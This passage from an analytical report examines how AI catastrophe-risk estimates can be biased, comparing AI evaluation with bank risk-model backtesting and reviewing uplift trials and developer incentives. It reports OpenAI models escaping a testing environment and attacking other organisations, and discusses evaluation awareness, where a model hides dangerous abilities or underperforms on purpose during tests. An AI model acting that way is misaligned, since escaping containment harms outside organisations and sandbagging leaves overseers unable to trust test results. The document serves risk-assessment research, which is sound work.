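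The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose AI models already on sale have raised the expected damage in the example from $48 million to $150 million. If the new model is compared with them, its uplift is $18 million instead of $120 million. This comparison is fair if attackers would otherwise use the existing models. But if every developer makes this comparison, no developer is held responsible for the other $102 million.

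An assessor can also shrink the uplift by choosing high figures for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues found that values for the same statistic differed widely between sources, and that ransom payments can vary a lot from year to year. If each of the five baseline probabilities is 5% higher (0.84 instead of 0.80 for the first step, and so on), the baseline rises from $48 million to $61 million. Experts see the baseline before they answer, so they might raise their own figures too, but if they don't, the uplift falls by $13 million.

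### Which benchmark stands for ability

SaferAI's method converts an AI model's benchmark score into a risk estimate, so the choice of benchmark affects the estimate. For many factors, an assessor could defend using either BountyBench or Cybench. In October 2025 the best AI models were much further from mastering BountyBench than Cybench. The experts' estimates of uplift also rose more steeply from easy to hard tasks on BountyBench. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this was because BountyBench was more relevant to the factors they had matched with it or because the five tasks they took from it covered a wider range of difficulty. A factor tied to BountyBench may therefore show little uplift while AI models fail most of the benchmark's tasks, and much more once they can solve them.

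The assessor must then decide what counts as solving a task. A model that solves a task on 30% of its tries falls short of SaferAI's standard of nine times out of ten. But an attacker who can try ten times without penalty for failing has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent. Requiring reliability therefore makes sense for attacks that allow only one try, but it understates the danger of attacks that can be repeated.

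AI models also do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. One might fail the third-hardest task and solve the hardest. The assessor could reasonably place the model on the scale either below the task it failed or above the one it solved.

### Which experts answer, and what they think the question is

The clearest evidence that such choices matter comes from ransomware attacks on small companies, the only scenario that both human and AI-simulated experts assessed for SaferAI. The two groups' probabilities for the steps of the attack differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

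Three of the four factors are quantities that are multiplied together, so if each were 54% lower, the total would be about a tenth as large. In some comparisons, the two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten, which a check of only the probabilities would have missed.

It is unclear which group's estimates were more accurate, because nobody has observed the outcomes. Murray and colleagues warn that their totals may be systematically too low because of the simulated experts.

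The way experts express uncertainty can also lower an estimate, which partly explains the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the damage. Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $6 million. Under the PERT formula, the average is $1.75 million. A simulated expert puts the most likely damage with AI at $1.1 million, with a range from $0.8 million to $1.4 million. The best guess rises by 10%, but the average falls by 37%, to $1.1 million.

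Nothing in the study suggests that anyone exploited these effects. The researchers had no product to release, and they reported the gaps themselves. But a developer could now choose simulated experts knowing that they tend to give lower totals, and could truthfully say that they are cheaper and faster. It could also ask its own AI model to assess the risk from that model or its successor. Jackson and colleagues call this kind of arrangement circular and note that simulated experts' answers reflect their training, which the developer would control here.

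Human experts can disagree because they are answering different questions. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a study in which experts estimated the risk from scenarios in which AI systems persuade people. Those who gave low estimates tended to focus on the barriers to an attack. Those who gave high estimates seemed to assume that the attacker had overcome the barriers, and considered only how persuasive the AI system would be. If a risk model has a separate factor for the barriers, using the low estimates counts the barriers twice. For example, if attackers get past the barriers half the time and persuasion then works 40% of the time, the chance of success is 20%. An expert who has already allowed for the barriers will put persuasion at 20%, and the risk model will then halve that to 10%.

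The same misunderstanding can have a much larger effect on a chain of attack steps. Suppose each of five steps succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time. If they succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on whether the victim's security team is paying attention, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. In an intermediate case, where the first step has a 50% chance and each later step has an 80% chance once the previous one has worked, the attack succeeds about 20% of the time.

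SaferAI correctly asks experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous step did. If the steps are fully linked, the correct answers are 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1. An expert who overlooks the condition and answers 0.5 each time underestimates the attack's chance of success by a factor of sixteen. An assessor who leaves the condition out of the question will get the same result.

However, assuming independence does not always lower an estimate. The previous section's two alternative routes work 30% and 40% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 58% if they are independent, but 40% if the easier route works whenever the harder one does. To get the lowest figure, an assessor would treat the steps as independent and the alternative routes as linked.

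### Credit for safeguards

Murray and colleagues gave no credit for safeguards, reasoning that determined users can still get around those of leading AI models. A developer will want some credit for its safeguards and often deserves it, but the amount depends on what the developer counts.

The same accurate test result can produce very different risk estimates. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of harmful requests. If a developer reduces the uplift in the example by 90%, the estimate is $12 million. But a blocked attacker can rephrase the request and try again. After 20 independent tries, 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of attackers have got through at least once, and if one success is all they need, the uplift is $106 million. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because an attack may require many answers and the developer may ban people who keep trying.

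Developers also combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a "defense in depth" that includes training models to behave well, isolating them during research, blocking harmful use and monitoring. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the attacks that beat one layer also beat the others, one in ten gets through, and an estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of 100.

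A safeguard also has to be switched on to reduce risk. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think companies have often not had safeguards in place on the models they use internally. If so, a risk estimate that assumes the public product's safeguards would be too low for the company's own use of the model.

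### Which figure to report, and when to stop

Even when all the inputs are fixed, an assessor can choose how to summarise them. In the example, using the best guesses produces an estimate of $168 million, while the average that allows for lopsided uncertainty is $256 million. Setting the number of attackers and the damage per success at the top of their ranges raises the estimate to about $1.2 billion. If the risk threshold were $200 million, the developer could release the model if it used the best guesses, but not if it used the average.

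This difference can be large. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the average of the results based on human experts was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual results, because a minority were very high. The median, the result in the middle, would have been much lower. An assessor could defend the median as less sensitive to one pessimistic expert, but it ignores the size of the highest results, which a safety decision should take most seriously. Jackson and colleagues argue that risk thresholds may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while a central or even low estimate may be good enough for deciding which defences to improve first.

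Choosing among several unbiased estimates can also introduce a bias. Suppose five teams independently estimate the expected damage, which is actually $168 million. Each team's estimate is right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $50 million. The lowest of the five estimates will average about $110 million, or 1.16 standard deviations too low, and the second lowest about $143 million. A company that commissions five estimates and publishes the lowest will therefore understate the expected damage on average.

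Discarding outliers has a similar but smaller effect. One of SaferAI's human experts apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third its size, and another gave the same answer for every task. An assessor would be right to query both. But dropping only the highest of five answers and averaging the other four lowers the result in the example to about $153 million.

A developer can get the same advantage by commissioning estimates one at a time and stopping when one passes. With a risk threshold of $120 million, a single estimate of this kind has a 17% chance of passing. If the developer commissions up to five, the chance that one passes is 60%, and the developer can honestly describe each revision as an improvement. Real revisions reuse much of the same data, so their errors are less independent and the gain is smaller.

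*agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a method for assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a company could choose a definition of loss or a safety margin that favours approval. To guard against this, its experiments fix the definitions and the decision rule before anyone reads the results. When the records leave an outcome unclear, the method reports a range instead of a convenient value.

Short tests tend to understate what an AI model can do. A model that fails a task today might succeed with better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts, and testers who stop early may miss that ability. A tight deadline therefore benefits anyone who gains from a low estimate.

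### What a developer gains from a low figure

A developer has more reason to hurry if its competitors are close behind, because it can lose customers by delaying. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for AI development to slow down, amid fears that the industry was outpacing its safety measures (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Their public appeal suggests that they feel this pressure themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, likewise describes the high risks they foresaw as consistent with competitive pressure against precaution. The survey collected informed opinion and did not measure how any developer behaves.

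Investors and stock-based pay add to the incentive to approve a release. Anthropic has become a listed company, so shareholders can react at once to news of a delay. An employee with $2 million of stock loses $100,000 if a postponed release lowers the share price by 5%. Employees who hold shares would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, but unlike most people, they also gain from speed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes this comparison between company employees and outside scientists, and expects that involving outsiders would lead the industry to trade off safety and speed differently.

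A company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of harm, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost, even if courts took everything it had. If the harm were $50 trillion, it would bear at most a hundredth. Because the developer's share shrinks as the harm grows, its interests differ most from the public's in the worst scenarios, where there is also the least data to constrain an estimate.

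### Evidence of pressure on testing

Most of the publicly documented cases concern OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that the company was giving staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of that story, testing had become less thorough as OpenAI raced to release new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had a few days for a model called o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Testers may have had better tools for o3, so the quality of testing probably fell less than the time spent on it. But people involved in the work also complained about a lack of resources.

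A more serious case came to light in September 2026. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that security around the company's AI models was inadequate. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and attacked other organisations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The case is the closest known parallel to the JPMorgan case, because employees gave a specific warning, managers had a deadline, and the danger turned out to be real. But the employees warned about the security of the tests, and nobody is known to have changed a risk estimate.

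Several other reports are harder to interpret:

- The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
- An OpenAI safety employee, David Robinson, resigned and criticised the company's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards as problems emerge, in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).
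- OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers, who said this would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The company alleges a breach of trust, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees with direct knowledge of the two companies' unreleased models said in November 2026 that they feared executives would put profit before safety. The employees were anonymous and their fear was about future decisions, but their accounts do show that the worry is not confined to one company. Cases from other developers are scarce, which may mean that those developers behave better, or only that fewer of their employees talk to journalists.

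Developers have also made costly decisions in favour of safety. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity risk, the first model to receive that rating, and paused some training after the escape. It later dropped a planned release (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave outside assessors access to their most capable internal models, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

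The rating of GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence of restraint than the dropped release and the delayed training. OpenAI released the model despite its rating, and a company has less reason to avoid a high rating if the rating does not prevent a release. In the other two cases, the companies lost time.

These cases show that deadlines put pressure on safety work at at least one leading developer, but not that any developer has published a risk estimate that is too low. Economists could detect bias at banks because many banks had produced comparable figures for years, sometimes for the same borrower. AI developers have published few numerical estimates, and Cotra considers their claims about the risk of losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove. Outsiders therefore cannot yet use the methods that worked for banks to detect whether developers favour low estimates.

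### People who gain from a high estimate

The same choices can push an estimate up. Adding 30% to each of the four factors raises the estimate from $168 million to $481 million, twelve times the result of cutting each by 30%. An assessor can include far-fetched scenarios, assume that every safeguard fails, or report the top of the range as if it were the likely outcome.

A high estimate can help a safety team win a larger budget or a charity persuade donors that its cause is urgent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that assess AI systems and call for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and whose donors have given heavily to work on AI catastrophe.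 He also points to people who move between these organisations, their funders and the AI companies. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI, run a charity's AI programme and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism while politicians and companies debate who should check AI models. Shared donors and careers are a reason to examine an organisation's estimates closely, but they are weak evidence that any particular estimate is too high, just as a developer's hope of profit is weak evidence that its estimate is too low.

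An evaluator can also face pressure both to soften its reports and to make them harsher, and there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses. It might fear losing that access if its reports are too harsh, and disappointing worried donors if they are too mild. Cotra, who works at METR, is more concerned about the first pressure, and warns that companies could use "overly-friendly evaluators".

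Experts may lean towards high estimates without any financial motive, since people who believe AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers. The survey of 272 experts acknowledges that some biases may have inflated their answers, though it found them broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That is reassuring about the rough size of the risk, but a tenfold difference, such as between a 1% and a 10% chance of catastrophe, could easily decide whether a release is acceptable.

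A developer can release a model based on its own low risk estimate, but an evaluator with a high estimate usually has to persuade someone else to stop the release. For now, that makes a developer's bias toward low estimates more dangerous than an evaluator's bias toward high ones. This would change if evaluators could block releases, because an inflated estimate could then keep a useful and reasonably safe system from the public.

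## How to test an estimate of an event that has not happened

The surest way to find a biased estimate is to compare it with what happened. Banks can do this with VaR every trading day. AI developers can't do it for the worst harms, because those have not happened, but they can test many of the parts that go into an estimate.

### How banks test VaR

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) turned the comparison into a rule. A bank counts its exceptions over the latest 250 trading days. If its 99% VaR is correct, it should have 2.5 on average. The count determines the multiplier that converts average VaR into a capital requirement:

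| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

For the $100 million portfolio used earlier, moving from green to red raises the requirement from $22.1 million to $29.5 million.

Such a small count makes for a weak test. If the days are independent and each has a probability q of an exception, the probability of exactly k exceptions is:

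P(k) = C(250, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. If VaR is correct, q is 1%, and a bank has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time by chance. If VaR covers only 98% of days, q is 2%, and the bank is still in the green zone about 44% of the time.

| Days that VaR really covers | Shortfall in VaR, if losses follow a bell curve | Chance of landing in green |
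|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 89% |
| 98% | 12% | 44% |
| 97% | 19% | 13% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% |

No cutoff would pass nearly all the correct models and fail nearly all the faulty ones. The Committee therefore created the yellow zone, where a supervisor normally raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. These increases roughly offset what a bank gains from a low VaR, so the test can discourage understatement even though it often fails to detect it. If supervisors always apply the increases, a bank whose VaR is 12% too low will have an average multiplier of 3.32, compared with 3.05 for a bank with a correct VaR, and will hold only about 4% less capital.

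More data would make the test much stronger. Over ten years, a correct 99% model would average 25 exceptions, and a model that covered only 98% of days would average 50. Chance would rarely make their counts similar. But few banks keep the same model and similar positions for ten years.

A later test draws more information from the same 250 days. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of its current rules, a bank calculates two profit-and-loss figures for each trading desk every day. The first is the profit or loss that the risk model produces from that day's market movements. For the second, the bank revalues the previous day's positions at the new prices, using the pricing models behind its reported results. Neither figure includes trades made during the day, so the test does not use the desk's actual profit or loss.

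A desk passes if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and their cumulative distributions always differ by less than 9 percentage points. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the largest gap exceeds 12 points, the bank must use the regulators' standard method for that desk instead of its own model.

This test uses every day, not just the two or three with exceptions, so it can quickly reveal that a risk model omits something that affects the desk's profits. It does not check whether the model correctly predicts the size of future market moves. At UBS, it could have exposed the missing mortgage risk only after the prices of top-rated CDOs had begun to fall.

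### Why nobody can backtest a catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe has an annual probability p, and the years are independent. The probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p with 95% confidence, that probability must be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

It takes about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out an annual probability above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 years for 1 in 1,000. Four years without a catastrophe, about as long as ChatGPT has existed, rule out only annual probabilities above 53%.

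Ten years without a catastrophe would not settle many disagreements about how likely one is. Someone who thinks annual probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely to be correct should raise their confidence in the lower one only from 50% to 52% after those ten years.

Aviation can check much smaller probabilities because it has many aircraft. Ten thousand planes in constant flight would accumulate 10,000 years of flying in one year. For a catastrophe that affects the whole world, each year provides only one observation, and the AI models will have changed by the next year.

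Jackson and colleagues note that only outcomes could show that a risk model for an event that has not happened is valid, but the model's purpose is to help people avoid those outcomes. They suggest partial validation, which means checking some components when nobody can check the whole model.

### Trials of how much AI helps people

Researchers can check a single step of a scenario with a controlled trial, in which they decide at random who gets AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 to find out whether AI would help beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

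The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instruction, on tasks that used harmless materials. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

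Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing human cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural stages tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

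The trial's result rules out a very large effect of mid-2025 AI models on beginners, but not a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An assessor who reads "no significant difference" as "no uplift" would enter a ratio of 1 in the risk model, even though the best estimate is 1.4 and a ratio of 2.6 is also consistent with the data.

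The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. It could not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

Even the step it did measure was hard to interpret. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA and assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual step may have been as high as 41%.

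Bad advice from the AI models therefore explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The calculation is rough because those who chose wrongly may also have been less skilled in the laboratory, but it shows how splitting a failed task into steps can change a forecast for the next AI model.

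Tests on a computer can give a different answer from tests in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on written and coding problems in biology more than threefold, from about 5% to over 17%. A risk model that applied this increase to laboratory work would have an effect size more than twice Active Site's estimate. The result is still relevant to steps such as planning, where an attacker needs information more than manual skill.

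*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test of planning with an AI model before its release. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon. They asked 527 people with little relevant training to plan an attack with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, or the smuggling of nuclear material. One group had only the internet, and another had the AI model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

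The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as material if scores on at least one measure rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then gave the model additional safety training, updated its filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer met the standard.

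Setting the standard in advance was sensible, but requiring an effect on both new and revised plans makes real uplift easier to miss. If an effect has a 70% chance of showing up in new plans and, independently, a 70% chance in revised ones, it has only a 49% chance of showing up in both. Chemical plans, for example, improved in some operational respects when people revised them with AI, but the AI model did not meet the standard for that field. The Basel Committee treats unclear results the opposite way, requiring a bank in the yellow zone to show that its risk model is sound. That seems the better default for a release decision.

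Nobody carried out the plans, so experts still had to judge their chance of success. Those judgements were better informed because the experts had specific plans to assess, but the trial cannot show that the plans they rated highly would have worked.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term for these trials because the word does not specify the study design, the quantity estimated or the direction of the effect. The same vagueness can mislead someone building a risk model. The model needs a probability of success for each step, which is different from a benchmark score or a rise in an expert's score for a written plan.

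### Frequent harms and near misses

Some harms happen often enough that an estimate can be tested by counting them. In the invented example, AI raises the number of successful attacks from 48 to about 153 a year. Random variation from year to year would be around 7 attacks without AI and 12 with it, so one year of complete records could easily distinguish the two predictions.

Real records are far from complete. If victims reported only 40% of the 153 attacks, the count would be 61, not far above the baseline. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. A rise in attacks could also have causes other than AI. A comparison with past data is therefore more convincing if the risk model also predicts which kinds of attack will increase and which will not.

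Data on frequent harms are less useful for estimating rare ones. Suppose 100 attacks a year each cost more than $1 million, and the probability that such an attack costs more than x million dollars is x⁻ᵃ. If a is 1, an attack costing more than $10 billion happens about once in 100 years. But a year of data might show only that a is between 0.8 and 1.2. At 0.8, such an attack happens about once in 16 years, and at 1.2 about once in 630. The true uncertainty may be even wider, because the largest attacks may not follow the same pattern as the small ones if they involve different attackers or new methods.

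Near misses give some information about rarer events. Suppose an attack has to get past four safeguards, each of which stops 90% of attempts, and attackers try 1,000 times a year. If the safeguards work independently, 100 attempts a year should get past the first, ten past the first two, one past the first three, and one every ten years past all four. If investigators find 40 attempts in a year that got past the first two, they can correct the risk model long before a catastrophe. But near misses would reveal little about the last safeguard, because few attempts reach it.

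Near misses help only if someone records them, and Jackson and colleagues report that documentation is poor. Anthropic did change an assessment after incidents of this kind. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI to "low" from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how AI models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The revision is a good sign, but because both ratings are words, outsiders can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

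### Scoring the forecasters

Researchers can also test the experts who supply the inputs by asking them to forecast questions that will soon be settled, such as the result of a trial, and scoring their answers. A common measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 60% and it does not happen, they score 0.04 and 0.36, and the lower score is better. A difference on one question is weak evidence, because a good forecaster can be unlucky, but a consistent difference over many questions is evidence that one forecaster is better.

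Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters, to predict the Active Site result before anyone knew it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
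| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, while the virologists greatly overestimated what beginners could do. Dividing the second median by the first, though, gives a ratio of 2 for the superforecasters and 1.3 for the virologists, and the virologists' ratio is closer to both the raw result and the researchers' adjusted estimate. The virologists were worse at judging the baseline but may have been better at judging the proportional effect of AI. A risk model uses both, so its builders could ask different people for each. But the groups were small, and these differences could be due to chance.

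The result also slightly lowered the forecasters' estimates of the larger risk. In the first survey, their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion was 0.3%. After they learned the result, it fell to 0.2%. They gave a median of 0.7% for the case in which a later trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%. Recording such answers in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

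Forecasters disagreed less in the second survey, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may simply have moved towards the group. An accurate forecast of a laboratory trial is also only indirect evidence that someone can forecast an outbreak.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the estimate moves. The estimate in the invented example is $168 million, and suppose the risk threshold is $200 million. Varying the first step's probability of success between 0.8 and 0.9 gives estimates from $159 million to $178 million, all below the threshold, so a trial of that step could not change the decision on its own. Varying the damage per success from $0.6 million to $4 million gives estimates from $92 million to $613 million, a range that includes the threshold. The developer should therefore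 look for better evidence on damage first.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations, so an analyst should also vary several together. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the figures. A stable ranking shows that the risk model is consistent, but the model could still be wrong. Sensitivity analysis also can't reveal a missing scenario. At UBS, changing the volatility figures would not have revealed a position that the bank's systems had dropped from the reports.

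Some assumptions in a risk model are true at first but later become false. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing every assumption with its evidence and the model builders' confidence in it, then watching for new evidence that would overturn it. SaferAI, for example, assumes in its risk models that defenders do not improve their defences in response to AI. Useful sources include incident databases, reports on attackers' methods and records of how people use AI models.

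Experts at a workshop broadly agreed that news of a new kind of attack or a much more capable AI model should prompt an update to the estimate, without waiting for a scheduled date. This works only if someone has access to the information and a duty to act on it. It also can't cover assumptions that nobody noticed they were making, such as UBS's belief that it could always sell its mortgage securities within a month.

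### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave differently during a test if it can distinguish the test from ordinary use, whereas backtesting a bank's portfolio does not change how the portfolio behaves. The model could hide a dangerous ability or behave more safely than it would after release. Experts at the workshop listed this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among their concerns about benchmarks.

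Even a moderate chance that an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability makes a negative test result much less informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and a test detects the ability 90% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.4%. But if a model with the ability would deliberately underperform half the time, the test detects the ability only 45% of the time, and the chance falls only to 12%. Repeating the test will not help much if the model recognises it every time.

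An AI model may be less likely to recognize a trial with human participants as a test, because weeks of ordinary questions from beginners look less like a test than a standard benchmark does. These trials also measure how much the model actually helps people. But they can't show what it would do on its own initiative, which is the main concern in scenarios where people lose control of it.

### Results that go out of date

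Participants in Active Site's trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. METR (2026) notes that developers released four leading AI models during the trial. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is far too little time for such a trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though METR considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money.

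METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model between trials. This could also help with the problem that risk models go out of date quickly. SaferAI's method uses a curve that links benchmark scores to probabilities of success, and a trial measures one point on it. A second trial with the same design but newer AI models would show how steeply the curve rises.

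Under the proposal, a developer may release a model before the next trial shows whether the release was safe. METR considers this tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards later, but not when the release is irreversible or the possible harm is too great. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would therefore need the evidence first.

### Can anyone quantify such a risk?

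Some critics would reject any attempt to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They argue that such events involve deep uncertainty, where people disagree about how harm could occur as well as how likely it is, so a probability may be no more than an opinion expressed as a number. Taleb made a similar argument about rare losses in banking, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI.

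The forecasts of a major outbreak partly support the critics. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, and averaging such answers hides more disagreement than it resolves.

Deciding whether to release an AI model requires a judgement about its risk, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Suppose releasing a model would bring society $500 million in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the developer weighs costs and benefits equally and has no other harms to consider, release makes sense only if it raises the probability of the catastrophe by less than 0.05 percentage points. A developer that calls the probability unknowable and releases the model anyway is still acting as if the increase were below that threshold.

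The Basel Committee defended its backtest in a similar way in 1996, writing that a limited and imperfect framework was better than purely judgmental standards. But the Committee had 250 results a year from each bank, while an AI developer has none for a catastrophe. The argument therefore supports making an estimate but gives little reason to trust a precise one.

Jackson and colleagues require only that a risk model help people make reasonable decisions, not that it predict the future exactly. An estimate within a factor of ten may be enough. If the plausible range for the added probability in the example were 0.0001% to 0.001%, the whole range would fall below 0.05%, and the uncertainty would not affect the decision. If the range were 0.01% to 1%, averaging the experts' answers could not settle the question, and the developer would need either better evidence or a rule for acting without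 it.

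## What bank supervisors ask of model validation

A test does little good if the person running it wants the risk model to pass, or if nobody acts on a bad result. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, tried to address both problems in their joint *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It was the US standard for checking banks' models, including VaR models, until April 2026, when the agencies replaced it with a looser text.

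Both texts address how an organisation can get an unbiased check on a number it would like to be low. AI developers face the same problem, though neither text covers them.

### What counts as a model, and how one does harm

The 2011 letter defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model results. A model may contain a basic error, like the formula error in JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheet. People may also misuse a sound model, as when directors treat a one-day VaR as a sign that the bank would survive a housing crash.

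The letter's definition of a model covered any quantitative method that turns input data into numerical estimates, even if every input was an expert's judgement. SaferAI's estimates of cyberattack damage would have qualified. They would also have needed close attention, because the agencies held that model risk rises with uncertainty about the inputs and with the size of the possible consequences.

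### The three parts of validation

To evaluate conceptual soundness, a validator asks whether a model's design makes sense. The validator reads the documentation, checks the evidence for the methods and variables, and judges whether the modeller's choices were careful and well informed. At UBS, a validator might have asked why five years of stable prices for AAA-rated securities were a fair guide to the risk of super senior CDOs. Someone could have asked this in 2006, because the question didn't require data on losses.

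Ongoing monitoring means checking that a model still suits its use as products, clients and markets change. It can include benchmarking, in which the validator compares the model's inputs and results with those of alternatives. If a new VaR model gave half the figure of the old one, benchmarking would reveal the difference, but someone would still have to find out which model was wrong.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what happened. Backtesting is one form of it, and the letter specifies that a backtest should use a period the modellers did not use to build the model. Otherwise a model can look accurate only because someone adjusted it to fit the old data.

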